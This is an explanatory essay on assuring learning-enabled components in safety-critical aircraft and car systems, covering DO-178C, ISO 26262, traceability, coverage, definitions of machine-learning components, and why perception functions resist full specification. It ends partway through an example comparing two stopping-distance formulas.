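# Learning-enabled components: what they are and why they cannot be assured like other software

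## What does it take to assure a conventional piece of software?

A learning-enabled component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from machine learning rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Engineers use the term for parts of aircraft, cars and other machines whose failures can kill. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image and one that estimates from a photograph how far an aircraft is from the middle of the runway. Conventional software has run critical parts of such machines for decades. The industries that build them have established methods for deciding when a program is fit for use, which they developed for code that people write and other people can read.

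*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) defines assurance as justified confidence that a system has the properties required of it, such as safety and reliability. Most of the effort goes into justifying that confidence, which starts from a specification, a statement of what a component must do for every input it may receive. Verification checks the component against its specification, and validation checks the specification against what people need in actual use. A component can pass verification and still be dangerous if its specification is wrong.

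### Down and up the V

Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the version in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics and software of cars, and note that aviation, railways and nuclear power take a similar approach. The left arm of the V goes down from identifying dangers to writing code, and the right arm goes back up through testing. A made-up alarm, far simpler than anything in a real cockpit, can illustrate the steps. It sounds when an aircraft strays too far from the runway's centreline.

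Work begins with a hazard, an event or state that could lead to harm. Here the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the runway and the crew fails to notice. From the hazard the engineers derive a safety requirement: the crew must get a warning in time to steer back. That is still too vague to program. Knowing the width of the runway and how quickly pilots react, they refine it into a software requirement: the alarm sounds whenever the nose wheel is more than 5 metres from the centreline, on either side, and stays silent otherwise. In the design, the program receives the distance in metres as a single number, negative to the left of the line and positive to the right, and switches one output on or off. Only then does somebody write the code:

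```
1  alarm := false;
2  if distance > 5.0 or distance < -5.0 then
3      alarm := true;
4  end if;
```

At every step down, reviewers check the new description against the one above it. Testing then goes back up through the same levels. A unit test runs these four lines alone, with distances as input, and compares the output with what the requirement prescribes. An integration test runs them with the position sensor and the loudspeaker. In the system test at the top, engineers put the whole aircraft on a runway, steer it off the line and check that the crew hears the warning in time.

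Tests at that level also serve validation, because they can expose a requirement that was wrong from the start. The 5-metre rule would set off the alarm every time a pilot turned off the runway onto a taxiway. The code would match its specification, but crews would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

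### Tracing and covering the code

Traceability is the set of recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement or test it, and from each of those back to the requirement. For the alarm, the whole record fits in a small table.

| Requirement | Code | Tests (distance in metres → expected result) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound when more than 5 m to the right | `distance > 5.0` in line 2; line 3 | 6.0 → alarm |
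| Sound when more than 5 m to the left | `distance < -5.0` in line 2; line 3 | −6.0 → alarm |
| Stay silent at all other distances | line 1 | 0.0, 5.0 and −5.0 → silence |

Reading from left to right, a reviewer can check that every requirement has code that implements it and tests that exercise it. Reading from right to left, the reviewer can check that every line of code has a requirement that explains it. For example, a programmer might leave in a line that mutes the alarm at low speed, added for convenience on the test bench. Tests drawn from the requirements might never run that line, but the reviewer would see that no requirement accounts for it.

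To catch such leftovers, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that a set of tests has exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the grades of coverage used in aviation. *Statement coverage* means that every statement has run at least once. For the alarm, one test at 6.0 metres is enough, but a broken alarm that never stopped sounding would also pass it. *Decision coverage* means that every decision has come out both true and false, which takes tests at 6.0 and 0.0 metres. If the programmer had typed −50.0 instead of −5.0, both tests would still pass, and the alarm would stay silent through a long drift to the left. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires testers to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here that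 takes a third test, at −6.0 metres, which would expose the typing error.

MC/DC is a compromise that keeps the number of tests manageable. Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC needs as few as *n* + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report real avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. At a hundred tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could require only 37 tests.

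Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, but it cannot replace requirements. If the programmer had forgotten the left side of the runway, a tester who wrote tests by reading the code could reach full coverage without noticing the omission. Aviation developers therefore derive tests from the requirements first, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Rushby points out that, at the strictest grade, this has the useful side effect of forcing the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests derived from them could not otherwise reach every branch.

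### Why regulators grade the work and not the failure rate

Regulators set numerical limits on how often failures may occur for an aircraft as a whole, but not for its software alone. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures by severity and allows a catastrophic one a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. Rushby gives one derivation of this figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures, then each of those hundred failures must occur less than once in a billion hours for none to be likely in the life of the fleet.

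Nobody can measure a rate that low by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a sound estimate. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate would also take too long. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that the last bug to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

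Unlike a pump or a bearing, software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and for any given input the program either meets its specification or does not. Failures look random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Testers could once try everything in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that they may be unable even to determine all the possible states of a complex one. It relies instead on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible consequences of a failure are worse.

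The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one, and the European regulator accepts the same text under the name ED-12C. The standard sets out objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence to produce. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E. The counts of objectives in the table below are the ones Rushby gives for the previous edition, DO-178B (1992).

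| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives (DO-178B) | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 | statement and decision |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 | statement |
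| Minor: slightly reduced safety margins | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 | none |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none | none |

If the alarm's failure to sound counted as a major failure, its software would be Level C, and the single test at 6.0 metres would meet the structural coverage target. The testers would still need a test to the left, because the requirements mention that side. Levels also differ in how many objectives must be met by someone independent of the development team.

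ISO 26262, the standard for cars, grades safety requirements on a similar scale with the letters reversed. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels run from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to ways of deriving tests. The recommendations for these methods vary with the level. Developers gather the results into a safety case, a documented argument that leads from the hazards through the requirements to the evidence.

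There is a gap in the logic here, and Rushby is unusually frank about it. The tolerable failure rates are probabilities, while the objectives all concern correctness, and developers simply meet more of them at higher levels. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? Rushby's answer, building on earlier work by other researchers, is to treat the software as *possibly perfect*, meaning that it may contain no fault that would ever cause a safety failure. Then

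P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

More rigorous development lowers the probability that the software is imperfect, and testing can put an upper limit on the probability that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and test it heavily to show that it will still rarely fail. Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so its assurance depends entirely on how rigorously the software was developed.

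Rushby doubts that this care achieves a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. When his paper appeared, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, but several serious incidents had involved software, and they suggested a rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour. After allowing for the heavy testing of complete aircraft, the Level A process itself might leave a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the software is imperfect. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, are more sceptical in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. No objective in DO-178C directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct, and a good accident record may owe as much to careful companies as to the standard they follow. The conventional method is therefore a weaker benchmark than its paperwork implies, because nobody has shown which parts of it produce its good record in service.

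### Machine learning and the taxiing aircraft

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of instructions. In the kind most relevant here, each training example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a photograph of a runway with the true distance from the centreline. A neural network is a large formula that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the value of each parameter during training. It runs the examples through the network, compares the outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error.

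After training, the network processes inputs for which nobody has supplied an answer, a phase called inference. Engineers estimate how well it will perform by using a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of the training. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes networks that continue to adjust their weights in operation from those whose weights stay frozen after development. A frozen network is like an ordinary program in that the same image always produces the same output.

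Asaadi and colleagues built an example similar to the alarm, in which an unmanned aircraft has to taxi autonomously along the centreline. A camera on the wing, pointing towards the nose, delivers colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. A neural network with around a hundred layers and more than two million parameters converts each image into the nose wheel's distance from the centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. A conventional program uses this distance to control steering and thrust. The hazard is again that the aircraft leaves the runway, and the system has to prevent this at night, in rain, in poor visibility and in crosswinds.

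The training images came from a commercial flight simulator, which could record the true distance with each one. They showed one airport at noon in clear weather, and runways where parts of the centreline were hard to see. The simulator could also produce fog, overcast skies and evening light, which the researchers held back for later trials.

The alarm could also take its distance input from this network. Its four lines of code would be as correct as before, but the alarm would stay silent whenever the network wrongly placed the aircraft on the line.

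### What the conventional method takes for granted

Every step of assuring the alarm went smoothly because its required behaviour can be stated in one sentence that covers every possible distance, including distances nobody tested. ISO 26262 relies on this kind of completeness throughout. Salay and Czarnecki observe that the left arm of its V model assumes complete safety requirements, against which engineers can check each refinement, and that aerospace practice makes the same assumption.

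A colleague can also read the alarm's code. Line-by-line reviews depend on this, and so do automatic analysis tools, because somebody has to understand the implementation to interpret their results. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on each condition by counting the recommended methods that remain usable without it, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an implementation that people cannot interpret, nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

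Finally, each piece of the alarm's code exists because of a requirement. Deleting `distance < -5.0` removes the warning on the left and leaves the warning on the right unchanged. Traceability depends on this correspondence between code and requirements. Engineers also rely on it when no test runs a line of code and they infer that a test is missing or that the line performs an unintended function.

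## What counts as a learning-enabled component?

Some vehicle components fall between the alarm's four lines of code and the taxiing aircraft's neural network. A filter that smooths a noisy position signal may use constants that engineers tuned on recorded data. A collision-avoidance system may look up its advice in a table computed in advance. Developers need to know whether such components count as learning-enabled, because that affects what evidence they must produce.

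### Two definitions

The term "learning-enabled component" comes from Assured Autonomy, a research programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In announcing the programme, DARPA (2017) argued that existing assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it enters service. In a briefing titled *Assured Autonomy*, the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), judged that engineers could assure the safety of a manual brake-by-wire system, in which the pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes, but that nobody could assure the safety of a system that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. The automatic system uses a camera, a trained neural network that interprets the images, and a controller that learns how the vehicle responds.

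DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* web page defines a learning-enabled component as one "whose behavior is driven by 'background knowledge'". The component acquires and updates that knowledge through a "learning process" and operates in "a dynamic and unstructured environment". A learning-enabled system contains at least one such component. DARPA kept the wording general so that the same tools could serve different kinds of machine learning. Its examples include classifiers that learn from labelled data, learned models of how a machine moves, and controllers from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and adjusts its choices according to rewards. In Neema's illustration, an unmanned ship would use all of these to recognise other vessels, predict how they will move and work out tactics for following one that is trying to get away.

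Asaadi and colleagues, whose taxiing study DARPA funded, define learning-enabled components more briefly as "(software) components that leverage knowledge acquisition and machine learning processes". Their definition doesn't mention updating or the environment. Neither definition is precise enough to settle a doubtful case, and both give some odd results if read literally.

### Knowledge, updating and environment

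"Knowledge" here means the values of a model's parameters, which encode regularities in data. A very small model is enough to show how a parameter can hold knowledge. Suppose engineers want to predict how far a taxiing aircraft will travel between a warning and a complete stop. With *v* as the speed in metres per second, they might use the formula

distance = a + b·v + c·v².

The engineers can calculate the three coefficients from physics. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground that allows the pilot three seconds to react and has an assumed maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. These figures give a = 0, b = 3 and c = 1/12, and a stopping distance of about 66 metres at 30 knots. Alternatively, the engineers can record a few hundred stops and use an algorithm to find the best-fitting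 coefficients.

The two methods may produce almost the same numbers, but the numbers have different justifications. Anyone who doubts the 3 in the first version can check how quickly pilots react. The fitted coefficients summarise what happened in the recorded stops, including the state of the tyres and the habits of those pilots. If every recording came from a dry runway, the formula will predict too short a distance on a wet one, and nobody could tell that from reading the formula. The taxiing network's two million parameters likewise summarise the data used to train it.

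Some learned models are easier to interpret than others. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of a Bayesian network for forecasting weather, a diagram of linked probabilities whose nodes stand for familiar things such as temperature. It contains learned knowledge just as a neural network does, so although many learning-enabled components are hard to interpret, that cannot be what defines them.

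The verbs in the two definitions also matter. An engineer might run a learning algorithm over old flight data, notice that most runway departures happen in a crosswind, and write a rule about crosswinds by hand. That rule "leverages" machine learning, but its behaviour comes from a line of code that a colleague can read and question. DARPA's "driven by" rightly excludes this case. "Knowledge acquisition" is also ambiguous, because builders of expert systems have long used the phrase for interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Only the words "machine learning" exclude such systems from the definition by Asaadi and colleagues.

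A component does not have to keep learning in service to count as learning-enabled. DARPA's definition seems to require this, because it combines "acquired and updated" with "while operating", and read that way it would exclude every frozen network. DARPA wanted methods that could cope with updating, but its programme also covered networks trained beforehand. Neema's automatic brakes contain a "trained" network alongside the controller that learns, and the monitors requested in the briefing are meant to detect when operating conditions move away from those of training. The taxiing network of Asaadi and colleagues learned only before installation. Their later paper, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), treats learning in service as one way in which a system might change after approval.

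The definition should not depend on the environment either. In *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) built a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipe along the seabed, and gave it three interchangeable path planners. One is a conventional algorithm that receives the pipe's exact position from the simulator, which no real vehicle could do. Another steers through a fixed list of points. The third, a neural network, is the only one that is learning-enabled, although all three can guide the same vehicle through the same water. It learned to imitate the conventional algorithm using only camera images. Its training data came from 24 simulated runs, covering six pipe shapes and their mirror images, each followed once closely and once with added noise.

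DARPA's clause explains why engineers use learning. They cannot write rules for every situation in an unstructured environment. The environment also affects how much evidence a component needs. A network that reads dials in a control room with constant lighting is easier to test than one that detects pedestrians in the rain. But moving a network from the street to the control room would not change its parameters, and their justification would still come from the training data.

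### How far the component extends

People can agree that a system has learned something but disagree about which part of it to call the component. Salay and colleagues use a narrow definition. Their "ML component" is a trained model, as opposed to a "programmed component", which a person or a code generator writes in a programming language.

The contrast between programmed and ML components works well during design, but less well once a model is on an aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues propose a workflow in which developers produce source code from the trained network, which is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Under a literal reading of Salay and colleagues' definitions, this code is both a programmed component and an ML component. Its behaviour still comes from the training data, so the origin of the behaviour is a better basis for classifying it than the form of the file.

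Aviation standards use a larger unit. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. The constituent may include hardware, and developers assure it as a single entity. The European aviation regulator, EASA, defines a similar "AI/ML constituent" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It supports one function and combines at least one piece of hardware or software that contains a model with the conventional pieces that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs.

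The two definitions of a constituent differ only in whether it can be smaller than an item, the aviation term for a piece of hardware or software at the lowest level of a design. EASA's constituent is always a collection of items. SAE International and EUROCAE also allow a constituent to be part of one item, so a small model and its data processing can sit inside a larger conventional program. The rest of that program then stays under the existing rules, and the developers have to define the boundary between the two within a single piece of software.

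Pai's braking system shows why it matters where the boundary of a learning-enabled component is drawn. A network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. A short program then confirms a sign only if the network has found one in enough of a set of 12 images. Earlier researchers had counted this program as part of the braking controller, but Pai includes it in the machine-learnt component. The safety assessment allows the component to miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an average flight passes two signs.

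Suppose confirming a sign takes six detections in 12 images, and the network's misses are independent of each other. The network could miss the sign in 12% of images and still leave only about 1.6 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, which is within the target. If the component is the network alone, its developers need a target for each image, and somebody else has to show that meeting it gives an acceptable rate for each sign after the controller's program has processed the detections. If the component includes the program, one team is responsible for the output that the crew relies on. That team also has to justify assuming that the misses are independent, which is doubtful because successive images show the same sign in the same light.

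*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a similar division of responsibilities across the whole development under the draft aviation standard. System engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and use it to derive the conditions for the constituent. These conditions determine what data the developers must collect. The developers design a model to meet the constituent's requirements and write one or more detailed descriptions of it, which software and hardware engineers implement.

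The system engineers therefore have to show that the constituent's requirements are the right ones. The machine-learning team has to show that its data cover the stated conditions and that the model performs well enough. The implementers have to show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves as the description prescribes, which they can largely do with conventional methods. Drawing the boundary around the model alone would leave out errors in the camera's data processing, while including the whole aircraft would make the boundary useless for deciding who does what.

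Some designs leave little choice about where to draw a component's boundary. In an end-to-end design, one network converts camera images directly into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path, so almost all of the driving software is a single learning-enabled component. Salay and colleagues advise against encouraging such designs under ISO 26262, the car safety standard, which assumes a stable hierarchy of components. Engineers might find parts with distinct functions inside the network, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them.

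### A working test

Both definitions, and the boundaries standards bodies have drawn, are easier to apply if one asks where a component's values came from. A component is learning-enabled if its outputs are determined by values that an algorithm fitted to examples or experience, and if justifying those values requires referring to that data. It does not matter how many values there are, what language the code is in or whether the values still change.

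| Component | What determines its behaviour | Learning-enabled? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier | weights fitted to labelled images | yes |
| Controller from reinforcement learning | weights fitted to rewards in trial runs | yes |
| Learned model of system dynamics | parameters fitted to recorded motion | yes |
| Linear regression with three coefficients | coefficients fitted to measurements | yes, but easy to review |
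| Adaptive controller | a fixed rule for changing its own settings in service | depends on the rule |
| Kalman filter with tuned constants | equations from theory, constants chosen by engineers | no |
| Lookup table computed by optimisation | calculation from a written model and stated costs | no |
| Hand-written expert system | rules supplied by specialists | no |
| Ordinary code written by an AI | source code that people can read | no |

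The top three rows are DARPA's examples, and no definition discussed here excludes them if updating is optional. However, if engineers use the learned model of dynamics only on the ground, to design a conventional controller, it is part of their evidence and not a component of the aircraft.

The linear regression could be the stopping-distance formula with three fitted coefficients. The sources mostly put it in the same category as a deep network, though many engineers would find that absurd. Neema lists statistical methods and decision trees among the techniques that the programme's tools should handle, and an EASA chart published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives regression analysis as an example of machine learning. Including regression does little harm, because a reviewer can plot the curve, compare it with the physics and see how it behaves at speeds nobody recorded.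 The data still need checking, but most of the conventional method remains usable. The test only identifies which components rest on data, and those components vary enormously in how hard they are to assure.

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that the aircraft is 4.0 metres from the centreline while the camera measures 5.0. The engineers have given the prediction a variance of 1 and the camera a variance of 4, meaning they trust the camera less. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 4.2 metres. The rule for updating the estimate comes from theory and is not learned, even though the estimate changes with every image. Reviewers can also check the camera's variance by testing the camera. If an algorithm had instead chosen both variances to fit a set of flight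 logs, the filter would be more like the regression.

The definitions disagree most clearly about adaptive controllers. Neema cites adaptive control that learns system dynamics as one thing that makes a braking system learning-enabled. Such a controller fits DARPA's phrase "acquired and updated" better than any frozen network does. EASA, however, defines adaptivity as a system's ability to change its feedback process in response to failures, threats or a changing environment, and warns against confusing this with learning during operations.

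By the working test, a controller that switches between settings its designers stored for different speeds is a programmed component. A controller that estimates from flight data how strongly the aircraft responds to its rudder is learning-enabled, though perhaps only in the mild way that the regression is. This distinction is a little artificial, because engineers can treat this response as one more changing quantity and estimate it with a Kalman filter. The classification may therefore depend on whether they call the quantity a state or a parameter.

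Optimisation also produces values that nobody typed in. To build a collision-avoidance table, engineers can write a mathematical model of how two aircraft may move and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres. A computer then calculates the action with the lowest penalty for each situation. The calculation uses no examples, and a reviewer can recompute any entry from the model and the penalties. Reinforcement learning could produce much the same table from simulated encounters, and that table would count as learned under the test. The distinction matters least in this case, because the quality of either table depends on how realistic the engineers' model is.

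Developers may also train a neural network to reproduce such a table in less memory. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique as its case study. The network is learning-enabled even though the table gives a correct answer for every situation it lists. A table and a file of network weights are both long lists of numbers, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has a category called the parameter data item for data files that software reads. Dmitriev and colleagues do not expect this category to be used for machine-learning models. One difference is that changing a table entry affects the situations that use that entry, while changing a single weight can alter a network's output for almost any image.

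Hand-written expert systems count as artificial intelligence but are not learning-enabled, because people supply their knowledge. Regulators may still want special evidence for them. EASA's 2024 paper covered only machine learning, but EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. If it does, its AI guidance will cover some components that are not learning-enabled.

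Code written by a trained AI is not itself learned. Salay and colleagues count generated code as programmed, and their reason applies equally to a language model that writes the alarm's four lines. A reviewer can read the lines, trace them to the requirement and measure the coverage of the tests. Any doubts about the model are then doubts about a development tool. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that AI tools may not need qualification (formal evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose) if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. A developer who relies on the output without such checks would have to qualify the tool. However, if the code calls a trained model while it runs, that model is a learning-enabled component of the system.

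### Determinism and autonomy

A frozen network is usually deterministic by EASA's definition, which requires only that the same input always produce the same output. Even so, people often describe learned components as unpredictable and conclude that they behave at random. On its *WG-114* page, which introduces the committee drafting the aviation standard, EUROCAE writes that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. The committee's own presentation is more accurate: "Once deployed, an ML model is software".

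A frozen network's errors are therefore systematic. If it misjudges the aircraft's position in a particular image, it will make the same mistake whenever it receives that image, and running the test a thousand times reveals nothing new. Pai can still define a probability of failure, because the inputs vary:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong.

Suppose the taxiing network fails on every image of a wet centreline at dusk and is right about all others. Its probability of failure is 0.001 at an airport where one image in a thousand is of that kind, and 0.02 at a rainier airport where one in fifty is, although the network is the same. As with conventional software, the failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably.

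The confusion more plausibly comes from training. Salay and colleagues note that training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce different results, because the algorithms search for a good set of parameters and many such sets exist. Each resulting network is deterministic, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Some systems are also nondeterministic in service, either because the model selects its outputs partly at random, as chatbots usually do, or because the processor adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding.

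The confusion between learning and autonomy goes back to the programme that popularised the term "learning-enabled component". DARPA describes autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no human supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. Neema compared a manual braking system, which had a human driver and no learned parts, with an automatic one that had learned parts and braked without the driver. The two systems therefore differed in both learning and autonomy, but a system can have one without the other. Hartsell and colleagues' underwater vehicle follows its pipe without human help even when the conventional planner is steering. Pai's sign detector is learned, but in the use Pai analyses it only warns the pilots, who decide whether to brake.

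EASA separates the two more sharply, reserving "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention. No component in this section meets that standard. EASA uses "advanced automation" for systems that work without human intervention under specified conditions. It grades AI applications by how much authority people give them, and at the lower grades a person still makes every decision.

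Whether a component learned its behaviour affects what evidence its developers can offer. The consequences of a failure depend on how much the component does without supervision, because a person supervising it may catch the mistake. In Pai's example, the pilots are also looking out for No Entry signs, so the safety assessment rates the loss of the alert as minor and allows it once in a thousand flight hours.

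## Why can its required behaviour not be fully written down?

The alarm's requirement fits in one sentence, but engineers tend to choose machine learning for tasks where they cannot write such a sentence. The standard example is a car component that must find pedestrians in camera images so that the car can avoid them. Its developers have no equivalent of the 5-metre rule to start from.

### The pedestrian argument

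*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) traces the problem to the knowledge that engineers use to turn a safety goal into technical requirements. For anti-lock brakes, this knowledge is physics, and the equations are complete enough to yield a full specification. Object recognition has no such equations, and nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. Engineers therefore collect samples, such as thousands of hours of driving video with the correct classifications, and fit a general-purpose model to them.

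This leaves a gap in the V between the safety goals and the software requirements. The goals concern a particular car and its hazards, whereas the software requirements describe a type of neural network and an algorithm for training it. Testers can confirm that each neuron, one of the small calculations that make up the network, works as designed, but they learn nothing from this about whether the car will brake for a person.

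Salay and colleagues applied this point to pedestrian detection. A colour image of the size used in the taxiing study consists of 216,000 numbers, three for each of its 360 by 200 pixels. A specification for a pedestrian detector that takes images of that size would have to give the right answer for every possible list of 216,000 numbers.

Rules usually define a category through necessary conditions, which every member meets, and sufficient conditions, which only members meet. Salay and Czarnecki give an example of each for pedestrians. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary, leaving aside people on stilts. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected and in a standing posture, is sufficient. A wheelchair user, someone who has lost an arm and someone whose head is behind a road sign all meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The same is true of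 dogs, litter bins and parked motorcycles, so these two rules are not enough to distinguish them from the people.

The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, arms, torsos and heads, so a program would need rules for finding those body parts in the pixels, and "leg" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian".

Salay and colleagues conclude that this kind of perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite a 2006 article by the psychologists Rouder and Ratcliff as evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples are needed too. But that article compares theories of how people classify things, so it cannot show that no adequate rule exists.

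### Impossible, undiscovered or stated elsewhere

People who call such a function unspecifiable may mean that no specification is possible, that nobody has found one, or that one exists only at a higher level than pixels.

For most images, it is too strong to say that the required behaviour cannot be fully written down. A frozen network is a complete rule, because it assigns an answer to every image. Many such rules exist, and the difficulty is knowing which one is right. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, assume a "ground truth function" that gives the correct answer for every input. This assumption is harmless for a clear photograph of a person on a crossing.

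For some images, though, there is no correct answer until somebody decides on one. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when two people would label the same image differently, every possible classifier has some error that training cannot remove. An image may also lack the necessary information. Spanfelner and colleagues mention the dummy cars that developers use in braking tests, which resemble real cars to the sensor but cause no damage in a collision. If a dummy and a real car produce the same signal, no function of that signal can classify both correctly.

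Spanfelner and colleagues claim only that nobody has found a specification. They say a correct relation exists for every input, but it is so complex that engineers have only samples of it. A specification could still be found, and whether one is known varies from task to task. For example, the networks proposed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have a complete target because they learn to reproduce an existing table.

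Salay and Czarnecki therefore recommend that developers first check whether they can specify the function completely, and program it if they can. Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. For example, "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers every pedestrian in that range, and engineers can implement it with radar, laser sensors and conventional signal processing. This is enough for a car that only has to avoid people, but not for one that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person.

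The remaining possibility is that the specification exists at a higher level. "Identify pedestrians" is complete in the sense that it leaves nobody out, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of running somebody over. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, make the levels precise with a distinction they take from the software researchers Zave and Jackson. Requirements (R) describe what people want to happen in the world, a specification (S) describes what the machine must do, and domain assumptions (D) describe the environment. Engineers have to show that

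D, S ⊨ R,

which means that the requirements hold whenever the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification.

"The vehicle shall avoid collisions with pedestrians" is a requirement in this sense, and engineers can test it without a rule about pixels. Bennaceur and colleagues ran a braking system in a driving simulator while an algorithm varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly for some small children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. Anyone can recognise these as failures, but engineers have no S for the detector from which to derive R in advance.

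Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose organising the whole design around the higher level. Safety requirements concern objects and how they move, so neural networks would translate sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with defined units, coordinates and levels of uncertainty. Engineers could then specify and verify much of what happens after that translation. This confines the problem to a smaller part of the system but does not solve it. Zheng and colleagues accept that the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete in open environments.

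The pedestrian argument is most convincing in this last form. Developers can state requirements about people and cars, but nobody has managed to translate them into requirements about pixels.

### Why examples do not fill the gap

A training set is at most a partial specification, because it gives correct outputs only for the inputs it contains. The number of possible 216,000-value images has about 520,000 digits. Almost all of these images are meaningless noise, but even the realistic ones vastly outnumber the images in any collection.

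The training examples may also be unrepresentative, and even a representative set contains few of the rare situations in which people get hurt. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a child running out from behind a parked car. A million training images would include about ten of these, and getting all ten wrong would lower a network's accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

The stopping-distance formula shows how little a set of examples settles. Suppose engineers have recorded stops at 6, 12 and 18 metres per second, and two formulas are available:

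A: distance = 3v + v²/12

B: distance = 3v + v²/12 + 15 sin(πv/6)

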